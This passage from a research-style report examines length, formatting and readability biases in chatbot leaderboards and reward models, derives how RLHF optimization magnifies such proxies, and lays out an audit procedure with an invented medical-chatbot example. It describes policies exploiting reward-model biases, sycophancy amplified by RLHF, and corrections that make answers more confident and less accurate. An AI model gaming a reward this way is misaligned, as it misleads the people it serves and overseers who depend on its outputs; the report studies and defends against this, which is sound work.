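Two weeks later, Arena added emoji and emotional tone to its style controls. A Gemini model classified the tone of each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. With the new controls, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in rank, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose. This is reasonable evidence that part of Maverick's score was correlated with its cheerful style, but Arena notes that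 tone may also correlate with quality.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer who offers early access to a model to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one planned for release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results. Choosing the variant with the highest score is a form of best-of-N, with the public as the scorer. Arena marks the winner's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. These votes correct a score that was high by luck, but a variant that won because of its style would keep that advantage.

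### Reading level in French votes

Neither AlpacaEval nor Arena's published style controls adjust for sentence length or reading level. The best evidence on these comes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Visitors compare two anonymous answers, as on Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner, measuring only the text that users could see when voting.

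Their main regression uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available, and covers 116 models. It is a Bradley–Terry model with thirteen added features. The table shows how much the odds of winning change when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on a feature and the others stay the same:

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
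| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | Yes |
| Bold text | +11.0% | Yes |
| Length | +8.3% | Yes |
| Headers | +6.8% | Yes |
| Emoji | +3.3% | Yes |
| Code blocks | +2.4% | Yes |
| Lists | +1.7% | No |
| Mean sentence length | +2.3% | No |
| Share of long sentences | −3.6% | Yes |
| Reading ease | −0.8% | No |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | −3.7% | No |

These effects are all modest. In an otherwise even contest, a 16.8% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning to 54%, and an 8.3% increase raises it to 52%.

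Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, which hardly depends on text length, unlike a count over the whole text. The result held when Zilinskas and colleagues used another measure of variety or left out words such as articles and prepositions, but the measure may still reflect how specific an answer is. The regression also included the ratio of distinct words to all words, which had a coefficient of −26.3%. Because that ratio falls as a text gets longer, the researchers do not interpret the negative coefficient as a preference for repetitive language. The remaining feature, the Coleman–Liau readability score, had a coefficient of +3.4%, which they do not interpret separately because the three readability scores overlap so much.

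The estimated effect of sentence length depends heavily on whether the regression controls for which model wrote each answer. An advantage of one standard deviation in mean sentence length was associated with 23.7% higher odds of winning without this control, but only 2.3% higher odds with it. The models that people preferred tended to write longer sentences, but an answer with unusually long sentences for its model had almost no advantage. A study that ignored which model wrote each answer could easily have reported a strong preference for complex sentences.

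The regression is a less sensitive test of reading level than the number of votes suggests. Flesch–Kincaid grade and the French version of reading ease are both weighted sums of sentence length and syllables per word. The regression includes both formulas and mean sentence length, which leaves little independent variation for estimating each coefficient. All three coefficients could be insignificant even if reading level as a whole mattered. Adding all the language features, including vocabulary variety, raised the share of votes predicted correctly only from 63.7% to 64.2%, so any overall effect of reading level in these votes is probably small. Fitting one readability formula at a time, with the same controls for length and formatting, would give a clearer answer.

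Formatting also mattered less in longer conversations. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after one exchange, and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. For vocabulary variety, the figures were 16.2% and 13.7%. Voters may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of what a model can do. But users decide whether to continue, so those who had longer conversations may also have asked different things.

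### What moved and what it was closer to

The full set of controls moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The live Compar:IA site controls for length and formatting by default. On July 27, 2026, GPT-5.3 was first on the site, but 47th when Zilinskas and colleagues switched the controls off. Mistral Medium was 28th with the controls and second without them.

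These changes may look like improvements to anyone who already believed that GPT-5.3 was the better model. To test this less subjectively, the researchers compared the rankings with benchmarks that do not depend on public votes. The table shows some of the rank correlations:

| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
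| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks in the study, and controlling for everything lowered it on six. None of the differences is statistically clear, so the adjustments may not have made the ranking worse, but nothing suggests they brought it closer to measured capability.

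The benchmarks are an imperfect standard as well, because a model can be excellent at science questions and still write answers that most people find hard to use. The Epoch index also has no matching score for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which had the largest changes on the live site.

### Length as bias or information

People disagree about these corrections partly because they disagree about what a ranking should measure. Suppose one model typically gives six useful points in 300 words and another gives four in 200. Voters who want thorough answers will prefer the first model, but a length control may rate the two as roughly equal because they provide the same amount of useful content per word. The raw result is right for someone who wanted all six points, and the correction removes a real advantage. But someone who needed only the four most important points had to read a hundred extra words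 to get them.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) proposed dividing an LLM judge's preference into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which depends on length. In their experiments, length affected the win rate through information mass. They recommend comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so that a difference in the amount of information does not decide the result.

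This explains why a judge's preference for longer answers can be reasonable, but it probably doesn't explain every case of length bias. Some of the judges that Soumik tested favored expansions intended to add no facts. Comparing only answers of similar length also ignores the useful skill of knowing how much to write.

In the Compar:IA votes, one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, and 6.3% higher odds among longer answers. This may be because length often adds useful information up to a point, and very short answers are more likely to leave out something readers need. But a superficial preference for long answers might also weaken as answers grow, so the pattern could fit either explanation.

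*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that requests often leave the right length unclear, so evaluators should state it in the prompt. Judges could then compare how well models answer within that length. This works for a benchmark, but visitors to a public leaderboard write their own prompts and rarely specify a length.

People also differ in how much text they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 participants in PRISM, the international dataset that Verhoeven and colleagues used. Participants whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This suggests some of the preference for length is deliberate. A leaderboard with one length coefficient for everyone averages over these differences. Adjusting for each person would be difficult,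 though, because most participants had only about six conversations. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

A leaderboard could separate a preference for formatting from a preference for content by randomly showing the same answer with or without Markdown and comparing the votes. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend this, and Soumik did it with two readers. Length is harder to randomize, because a shorter answer usually leaves something out.

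Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, as Arena does for four of its rankings. GPT-5.3 ranks first or 47th on Compar:IA, depending on how one treats length and formatting. These ranks don't show whether voters undervalued a good model that writes plainly or correctly preferred answers that were more complete and easier to follow.

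## Mathematical results on removing one bias from a reward

When Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty, its responses became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate. A short calculation shows how changing the reward for one feature can change another feature of the responses, even if the reward model ignores that second feature.

### How optimization magnifies a small bonus

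Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift maximizes the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where y is a response, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the average of log(π(y)/π*(y)). That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Adding β to a response's reward multiplies its probability relative to the others by e, or about 2.7.

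Now describe each response by a list of features x, such as its length and how confident it sounds. Suppose that in the starting model these features are jointly normal, with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and that the reward is a weighted sum bᵀx. Under the optimized policy, the density of x is proportional to

exp( −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + bᵀx/β )

Completing the square shows that this is again a normal distribution with covariance Σ. Only the means have moved:

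shift in the means = Σb/β

Take an invented example in which length has a standard deviation of 80 tokens, confidence has a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance is −40, so longer responses tend to sound less confident. Let β be 0.05, and let the reward depend only on length. A reward of 0.002 per token then shifts length by 6,400 × 0.002 / 0.05 = 256 tokens and confidence by −40 × 0.002 / 0.05 = −1.6:

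| Reward per token | Change in length (tokens) | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | +256 | −1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.001 | −128 | +0.8 |

The small bonus in the first row produces a large increase in length. A response one standard deviation longer gains 0.16 points, which on the Bradley–Terry scale gives it a 54% chance of beating an otherwise equal response. Because 0.16 is 3.2 times β, training lengthens the average response by 3.2 standard deviations.

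Removing the bonus completely returns both features to their starting values. If the developer subtracts 0.003 per token instead of 0.002, confidence rises even though nothing rewards it (third row). This happens because the policy now favors shorter responses, which were already more confident in the starting model.

The normal distribution makes the arithmetic easy, but the basic idea does not depend on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that for any bounded feature g,

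change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. When β is large, this is approximately Cov(g, r)/β, which for a linear reward is the same as the rule above.

With a smaller β, rare responses with very high rewards matter more and can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of a model's responses correct a user's mistake and half agree with it. The corrections all get a reward of 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% get 0 and 10% get 4, for an average of 0.4. At β = 4 the share of agreeing responses falls slightly, to 48%, but at β = 1 it rises to 70%. Best-of-N selection works similarly, but weights each response by a power of its reward percentile instead of the exponential.

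### Setting one coefficient to zero

Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's linear reliance on a set of features as the coefficients from a regression of the reward on those features:

g = (E[xxᵀ])⁻¹ E[x r]

E is an average over an audit set, the fixed collection of responses on which developers test the reward model. The simplest correction for feature i subtracts its fitted contribution:

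r′ = r − gᵢxᵢ

Repeating the regression with r′ gives a coefficient of zero on feature i and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, because regressing xᵢ on the full list of features, including itself, gives a coefficient of 1 on xᵢ and 0 on the rest. The corrected reward therefore always passes a test of the coefficient on feature i on the same audit set, whatever the correction does to the policy.

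If the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, the regression recovers the weights b from any audit set. Otherwise, the coefficients depend on which responses the audit set contains. Lamparth and colleagues constructed an example in which the reward also includes the square of one feature. If that feature is length, the reward falls with length among very short responses and rises with length among longer ones. When the audit set had the same average length as the starting model's responses, the coefficient was 1.0. When its average was 1.5 standard deviations lower, the coefficient was −1.4, so the correction added a bonus for length. In this example, the bonus happened to increase the true reward, while the correction from the first audit set reduced it.

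Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt also changes the regression, but not the policy, which only chooses among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend a version that measures rewards and features relative to their averages for each prompt.

### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policy optimized for the original reward with the one optimized for the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward, meaning the quality the developer cares about, has gone up or down, and whether the average of any other spurious feature has changed. A feature is spurious if, on the audit set, the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known.

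| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Even a correction that removes exactly the reward for length can overcorrect. If the starting model's longer responses tend to be better, a bonus for length indirectly improves quality, and removing the bonus loses that improvement.

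The right-hand column covers more than the word "substitution" suggests. In the invented example, removing the length bonus raises confidence by 1.6, back to its starting level. If confidence is spurious, this counts as a change in another feature, even though the policy has only returned to where it began. Comparing the new policy with the starting model, as well as with the biased policy, would distinguish this case from one in which the policy has found something new to exploit.

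### Why scores on an audit set are not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on an audit set can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. Their proof uses three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the reward model adds all three with equal weights, and the correction removes length. On the audit set, the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

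The same reward model and correction are then applied to four starting models, which differ only in how length goes together with the other two features. By the mean-shift rule, removing length changes confidence by −Cov(length, confidence)/β and quality by −Cov(length, quality)/β. With β = 1, this gives:

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
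|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, rewards and features are identical in all four rows, so any score computed from them is too. Adding features or harder test questions to the audit set does not help, because the set still contains no information about the starting model.

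In the two middle rows the correction lowers confidence, so the policy exploits confidence less, which makes this an odd example of a bias moving from one feature to another. But the proof also holds when the covariance between length and confidence is −0.5, and then the correction raises confidence.

Audit scores can still be useful, even though the theorem shows that they can fail to separate these outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with policy quality of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. An audit score this predictive is useful for rejecting bad reward models, but not for certifying that a particular correction worked.

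As an exception, a developer who knows β can estimate what the optimized policy will do if the audit set consists of the starting model's own responses, by weighting each response by exp(r/β). This works only when the optimized policy stays fairly close to the starting model. In the invented example with the length bonus, the average optimized response is 3.2 standard deviations longer than the average starting response. A sample of 1,000 responses from the starting model would usually contain at most one that long.

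Another weakness of accuracy and win rates is that they depend only on how the reward model ranks responses. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the rewards, so a correction can weaken or strengthen optimization overall without changing accuracy.

### What evidence would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can identify the class of outcome if they measure the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature in the outputs of two policies, one optimized for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. The proof is immediate because these averages define the classes, but developers can still use the theorem to decide what to measure.

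Averages from a finite sample vary by chance, so a test for whether a feature has changed must allow for random error. Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating a feature as changed if the difference is statistically significant, without correcting for the number of features. Leaving out the correction makes the test less likely to miss a real change, but it also produces more false alarms. With ten independent features tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

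They then looked for this evidence in 30 published papers on reducing biases in preference learning, and none of the papers provided it:

- Five methods reduced the true reward in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-N tests, and one of the two is the projection method of Fein and colleagues, which Lamparth had helped to develop.
- Twelve improved the policy's results, but the papers did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. ODIN, FiMi-RM and the rewritten training pairs of Kim and colleagues are in this group.
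- For the other thirteen, the papers did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality.

No paper in the survey measured how confident the policy's responses were, although a length penalty is quite likely to affect confidence.

The 30 methods may still have worked. Most of the papers appeared before Lamparth and colleagues set out what evidence was needed, and many reported real improvements in the policy. Some of the evidence of failure is also uncertain. In one setting studied by Park and colleagues, a length penalty lowered the win rate on a summarization task from about 56% to about 45%. They considered the drop insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each result came from a single training run, so neither view accounts for variation between runs.

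### How well the assumptions hold

The proofs treat a whole response as a single step, but in a long conversation or a task with many actions, each response affects what comes next. They also assume that training reaches the exact optimum, though real training usually stops well before it. These simplifications matter less than they may seem to, because a more realistic setting would not add information about the starting model to the audit set, and the positive result holds for any two policies, however the developer trained them.

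A more serious limitation is that someone has to choose which features to measure. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their test can rule out substitution only among the features measured. They cite another group's automated audit of the Skywork reward model they had used for training. The audit tested 17 features and found 10 that the reward model favored and an LLM judge disliked, including made-up quotations from officials and triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to measure.

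Length is also hard to classify as spurious or relevant, because some of it reflects useful content. The definition treats any feature with a real effect on quality as relevant, so a policy that starts padding its answers after a correction for sycophancy might not count as substitution. Averages can also hide changes, since average confidence may stay the same if half of the responses become more confident and the other half less.

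The positive result also requires the true reward of the policies' outputs, which in practice means ratings from people or an LLM judge. If the judge shares the reward model's bias, a harmful correction can look successful. But comparing two policies takes far fewer ratings than training a reward model. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within five percentage points. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers how to use a limited number of reliable labels to repair a reward before optimization, and shows that the remaining loss depends on which responses are labeled.

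Shapira and colleagues avoid part of the problem by constraining the policy directly. They derive the smallest change to the reward, measured by its effect on the policy, that keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. This guarantee holds at least at the optimum, but other features can still change.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

These results belong to a larger literature on Goodhart's law, which comes from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize four forms of the law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

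- Regressional: the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high measure also selects for error. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will miss some better players.
- Extremal: the measure and the goal go together among ordinary cases but not among extreme ones.
- Causal: the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising one does not raise the other.
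- Adversarial: someone deliberately manipulates the measure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, uses answer length to illustrate the causal form of Goodhart's law, in which a measure correlates with quality but increasing it does not improve quality. Critics' main objection to using readability formulas as a guide to writing was the same. Lamparth and colleagues add that correcting the measure can create a new problem of the same kind.

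The severity of the regressional form depends on the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. If the goal and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average on the measure is expected to be 2 points above average on the goal, so selecting for the measure still helps. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in the goal, the correlation between measure and goal can become negative among the top scores.

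Errors of this kind can also make the penalty for drift ineffective. Kwa and colleagues showed that the reward can then grow without limit while the KL divergence stays small. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses this result and proposes a different penalty, based on the Rényi divergence, which prevents the unlimited growth under certain conditions. A cap on response length limits a per-token bonus, but a few extremely long responses could still have a large influence.

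Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how quickly such problems appear. They used one reward model in place of human judgment and trained policies on imperfect copies of it. The original reward model's score at first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and later fell. The mean-shift rule gives the same square root. Shifting a normal distribution by s standard deviations produces a KL divergence of s²/2, so a divergence of K allows a shift of √(2K). The length bonus in the invented example produces a divergence of 3.2²/2, or about 5.1.

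How large the budget should be depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization cannot be expected to help and may do harm. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M and so increases the possible gain by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, formulas of this kind explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

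*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about much more capable systems. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. Even a crude proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

Limits on optimization reduce the damage from a length bias without removing the bias, and more data may not remove it either. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the labels can contain random errors but do not systematically favor long responses. In their experiments, the 70-billion-parameter model is also the standard for quality, so if it rates long responses higher than people do, extra length counts as an improvement.

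## How to audit a reward model or judge for these proxies

A developer can combine the methods from the earlier sections into a five-step audit, in which each step can reveal a fault that the previous ones miss. A fictional example with invented numbers illustrates all five steps. In it, a company wants to check the reward model it uses to train a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines.

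### Step 1: Choose the features and a reference

For length and reading level, the basic features to measure are word count, words per sentence and syllables per word. The Flesch–Kincaid grade is calculated from the last two, so it adds no information. The audit should also measure features that nobody plans to correct, because correcting for one feature can shift others. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

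Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a scorer should favor each feature about as often as people do on the same pairs. Zero correlation between the feature and the score is a poor standard, because readers often have good reasons to prefer a longer or plainer answer. The scorer and people can favor a feature equally often but disagree on individual pairs, so the developer also has to count those disagreements.

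Readers are unnecessary where one answer is clearly right. The math test by Fein and colleagues used correctness as its standard. For expressions of doubt, they specified a complete order for a reward model that is capable of the task:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct but hedged) ≥ r(wrong but hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

In the hypothetical audit, the company collects 1,000 questions with two chatbot answers each. Three patients compare each pair after reading a pharmacist's note on any errors in the answers. Without the note, they might choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, which is the mistake the audit is meant to detect in the reward model. Even with the note, the patients may share a bias that the pharmacist did not think to mention.

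### Step 2: Compare choices on ordinary answers

For each pair, the developer subtracts answer B's features from answer A's and fits a regression:

log-odds that A wins = b₁ × (difference in words) + b₂ × (difference in words per sentence) + b₃ × (difference in syllables per word) + …

A developer can fit the same regression twice, once to human readers' choices between pairs of answers and once to the choices of the reward model or judge. The regression predicts which answer is chosen from the differences in length, sentence complexity and reading level. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out. If a feature's coefficient is much larger for the reward model or judge than for the readers, that feature may be a proxy.

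In the invented audit, people choose the longer answer in 54% of pairs and the reward model chooses it in 66%. The regression attributes nearly all of this gap to word count. But random mistakes by the readers would pull their figure toward 50%, so the company has to check whether mistakes alone could explain the difference. If a share e of the majority verdicts is wrong at random, a true preference t appears as

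0.5 + (t − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

For a true preference of 66% to appear as 54%, the error rate e would have to be 37.5%. Two separate panels with that much error would agree on only 53% of pairs. The company asks a second panel to judge some of the pairs again, and the two panels agree on 75%. This implies an error rate of about 15% and a true preference of about 56%, so most of the gap between 54% and 66% remains.

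The developer should report results for individual answers as well as averages. Across the ten chatbots that wrote the answers, average length and average reward correlate at 0.8, but among answers to the same prompt, the correlation is 0.48. The lower figure is the relevant one for training and best-of-N.

The regression doesn't show whether the reward model responds to length itself or to something that usually comes with it, such as a list of side effects that the readers undervalued.

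### Step 3: Test rewritten pairs

Pairs that differ only in a chosen feature can show how that feature affects the model's scores, as far as a rewriter can keep everything else the same. In the invented audit, the reward model scores the padded version of an answer higher in 60% of pairs, while people prefer it in 35%. The model's target should therefore be 35%, not 50%. At these rates, the model and the readers must disagree on at least 25% of pairs, and would disagree on 53% if their choices were independent.

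Soumik used a different standard for LLM judges, counting a judge as correct when it rated an answer and its expanded version as a tie. This standard is simpler because it needs no readers. But if readers dislike padding, a judge that always declares a tie is also wrong.

In a second set of pairs, the incorrect response should have the more elaborate style, as in the hard comparisons in RM-Bench. The developer also needs easy pairs, in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, to catch a scorer that has overcorrected and now penalizes that style.

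Sentence length and word length need separate pairs. To change only sentence length, the developer can split sentences without changing any words, as in the light switch example. To change only word length, the developer could replace "drug" with "medication" in "The drug can make you sleepy." That raises the Flesch–Kincaid grade from about 0.5 to 6.4, although the two words have slightly different associations.

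In the invented audit, the reward model scores the split sentence higher in 49% of 200 pairs and the longer word higher in 52%, and the score differences are small. These results show no sign that it favors complex sentences or long words. The developer should report the size of the differences along with the percentages, because a scorer could rate one version higher every time by a margin too small to matter.

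Rewritten pairs can reveal a preference only for features the developer thought to change. The fictional company tested length and wording but not expressions of doubt, an omission that matters later.

### Step 4: Increase the optimization pressure

The developer has to examine outputs that the scorer has selected or that come from a policy trained with it, because accuracy on fixed pairs does not determine what a policy will learn. Best-of-N selection takes less compute than training a policy. The developer draws 64 answers to each of 500 new questions and, for each question, picks the answer with the highest reward among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64.

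The results from ordinary answers give a rough prediction. If length and reward are normally distributed among answers to a prompt, with correlation ρ, the selected answer should have an average length of

(average length) + ρ × (standard deviation of length) × m

where m is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64. The starting model's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 90. A true preference of 56% for the longer answer corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, which gives the right-hand column:

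| N | Words in the selected answer | Words expected from the readers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 244 | 217 |
| 16 | 276 | 229 |
| 64 | 301 | 238 |

Best-of-64 makes the answers 50% longer, much more than the readers' preference justifies. The figures in the middle column are what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.48. If length had risen much faster, that would have suggested that selection was favoring some kind of length that was rare in the original pairs.

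A short training run can move further from the starting model than best-of-N, so the developer should also do one, with several random seeds. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another. They also recommend reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after a correction, because accuracy does not reflect changes in their scale.

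These tests can reveal effects that barely change preference accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which Shen and colleagues retrained a reward model and its accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. But people found the policy trained on the new reward model useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the policy trained on the original. This was a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

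This step still depends on an unbiased judge of the outputs' quality.

### Step 5: Test what readers understood

The extra 100 words could be worthwhile if patients learn more from them. To test this, the company recruits 400 people and gives half of them ordinary answers and the other half best-of-64 answers. Both groups take the same test on how to use the medicine. The average score is 62% in each group, and the margin of error for the difference is about four points. The longer answers take longer to read and have no measurable benefit.

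Averaging across readers can hide opposite effects on strong and weak readers. Anderson and Davison cite Susan Kemper's finding that elderly adults had more trouble paraphrasing sentences with a long clause before the main part, such as "What I did interested my grandchildren." They had less trouble when the sentence contained the most important information in the passage.

The company should therefore include weaker and older readers, but it will need many more people to compare groups. If it divides its 400 readers equally into strong and weak, the margin of error for the difference between the effects on the two groups is about eight points, twice the margin for the overall effect. Reducing it to four points would take about 1,600 readers.

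Anderson and Davison considered the comprehension tests on which readability formulas are based among the least sensitive to specific features of language. A test that has patients explain the instructions in their own words, or apply two instructions at once, is more likely to reveal a missing connection. It should also measure their confidence, because homeowners in the insurance experiment sometimes became more confident and less accurate after reading the policy.

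A reader test covers only the points in its questions. Paid participants may also read more carefully than patients at home, which would make a badly written answer look better than it is.

### Repeating the audit after a correction

The hypothetical company corrects its reward model for length and repeats both tests. The corrected model passes both, with results close to the readers'. It chooses the longer answer in 55% of ordinary pairs, compared with 54% for the readers, and it chooses the padded version of an answer 37% of the time, compared with 35% for the readers.

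The company then repeats best-of-64, and a pharmacist checks 500 answers from each group:

| Measure | Starting model | Original reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 200 | 301 | 233 |
| Words per sentence | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| Answers that mention a relevant uncertainty | 40% | 38% | 21% |
| Answers without a factual error | 88% | 88% | 81% |

The answers are shorter but also less cautious and less accurate. The original reward model already had a bonus for sounding certain. The starting model's longer answers tend to contain more warnings, so the length bonus had been offsetting the certainty bonus. Correcting the length bonus removed that offset. The company missed this in the earlier steps because it had not tested expressions of doubt.

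The selected answers are now less cautious than the starting model's, so the correction has done more than undo the length bias's effect on caution.

Before spending money on another reader test, the company can try weaker versions of the correction. Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction c of it, and measuring quality at several values of c. If some fraction gives better answers than the original reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful. The company should then add rewritten pairs in which the two answers differ in how certain they sound, correct for both features, and test again.

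### Which readers set the reference

It seems best to let experts decide what is true and let intended users decide what is clear and how much detail they want. Intended users may not be able to tell whether an answer is correct. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that existing scorers already do better than non-expert raters on many tasks, so only very good annotations can improve them. Experts, however, may overlook what confuses users. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose but may no longer notice that a term is unfamiliar.

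Users differ in how much detail they want, so the developer should look for distinct groups of users before fitting a single reference. It might be better to let users state their preference.

Sometimes length or plain wording is part of the task. If a prompt asks for 100 words, the relevant feature is the distance from 100. A leaflet for children should use simple language, so a scorer that rates simpler versions higher may be doing its job. The developer can test whether it rewards clarity or just a low grade level by using pairs in which the two conflict. One version might have short sentences but omit "because," while the other keeps the connection and has a higher grade level. If children understand the second better and the scorer rates the first higher, it is relying on grade level.

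### How many features to track

A short list of features is easy to interpret but more likely to miss a proxy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and says it is unclear whether the method works for other features.

Automated searches can suggest candidate proxies. *BiasScope* (2026) searched for biases in LLM judges and found that an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model favored elaborate answers even when the extra detail added nothing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs and reduced them to six suspected biases, which are easier to test with rewritten pairs because they are more specific than "length" or "confidence." *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a detector that does not need the kind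 of meaning-preserving change specified in advance, though it has not been tested on entirely new kinds.

Every added feature also raises the chance of a false alarm. To limit false alarms, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from all L tests and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/L. It then treats the k results with the smallest p-values as significant. If the tests are independent, false alarms make up at most 5% of the significant results on average.

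Correcting for multiple comparisons can hide a real side effect. A sensible compromise is to flag every feature that changes significantly at the 5% level, then test the flagged features again on new prompts. The second test removes most false alarms without requiring very strong evidence in the first.

### What an audit costs

People are likely to be the main expense. Soumik reports that an LLM verdict costs about $0.001 to $0.015 with a method that shows each pair in both orders, so judging 1,000 pairs costs about $1 to $15. Lamparth and colleagues did their twelve short training runs with a three-billion-parameter policy on rented single-GPU machines.

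In the hypothetical audit, three readers judge each of the 1,000 ordinary pairs and 400 rewritten pairs, which takes 140 hours at two minutes per judgment. The test of 400 readers takes another 133 hours at 20 minutes per reader. At $20 an hour, the total is about $5,500, not counting the pharmacist, the second panel or the comparison of strong and weak readers.

A company with a large chatbot can easily afford this. A small research group might start with 100 rewritten pairs per feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. The margin of error is then about ten percentage points, so the group could detect the 25-point gap in the example but not a small one. A best-of-N test can show that answers are getting longer without new human judgments, so it is worth doing even on a small budget.

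### Published audit tools

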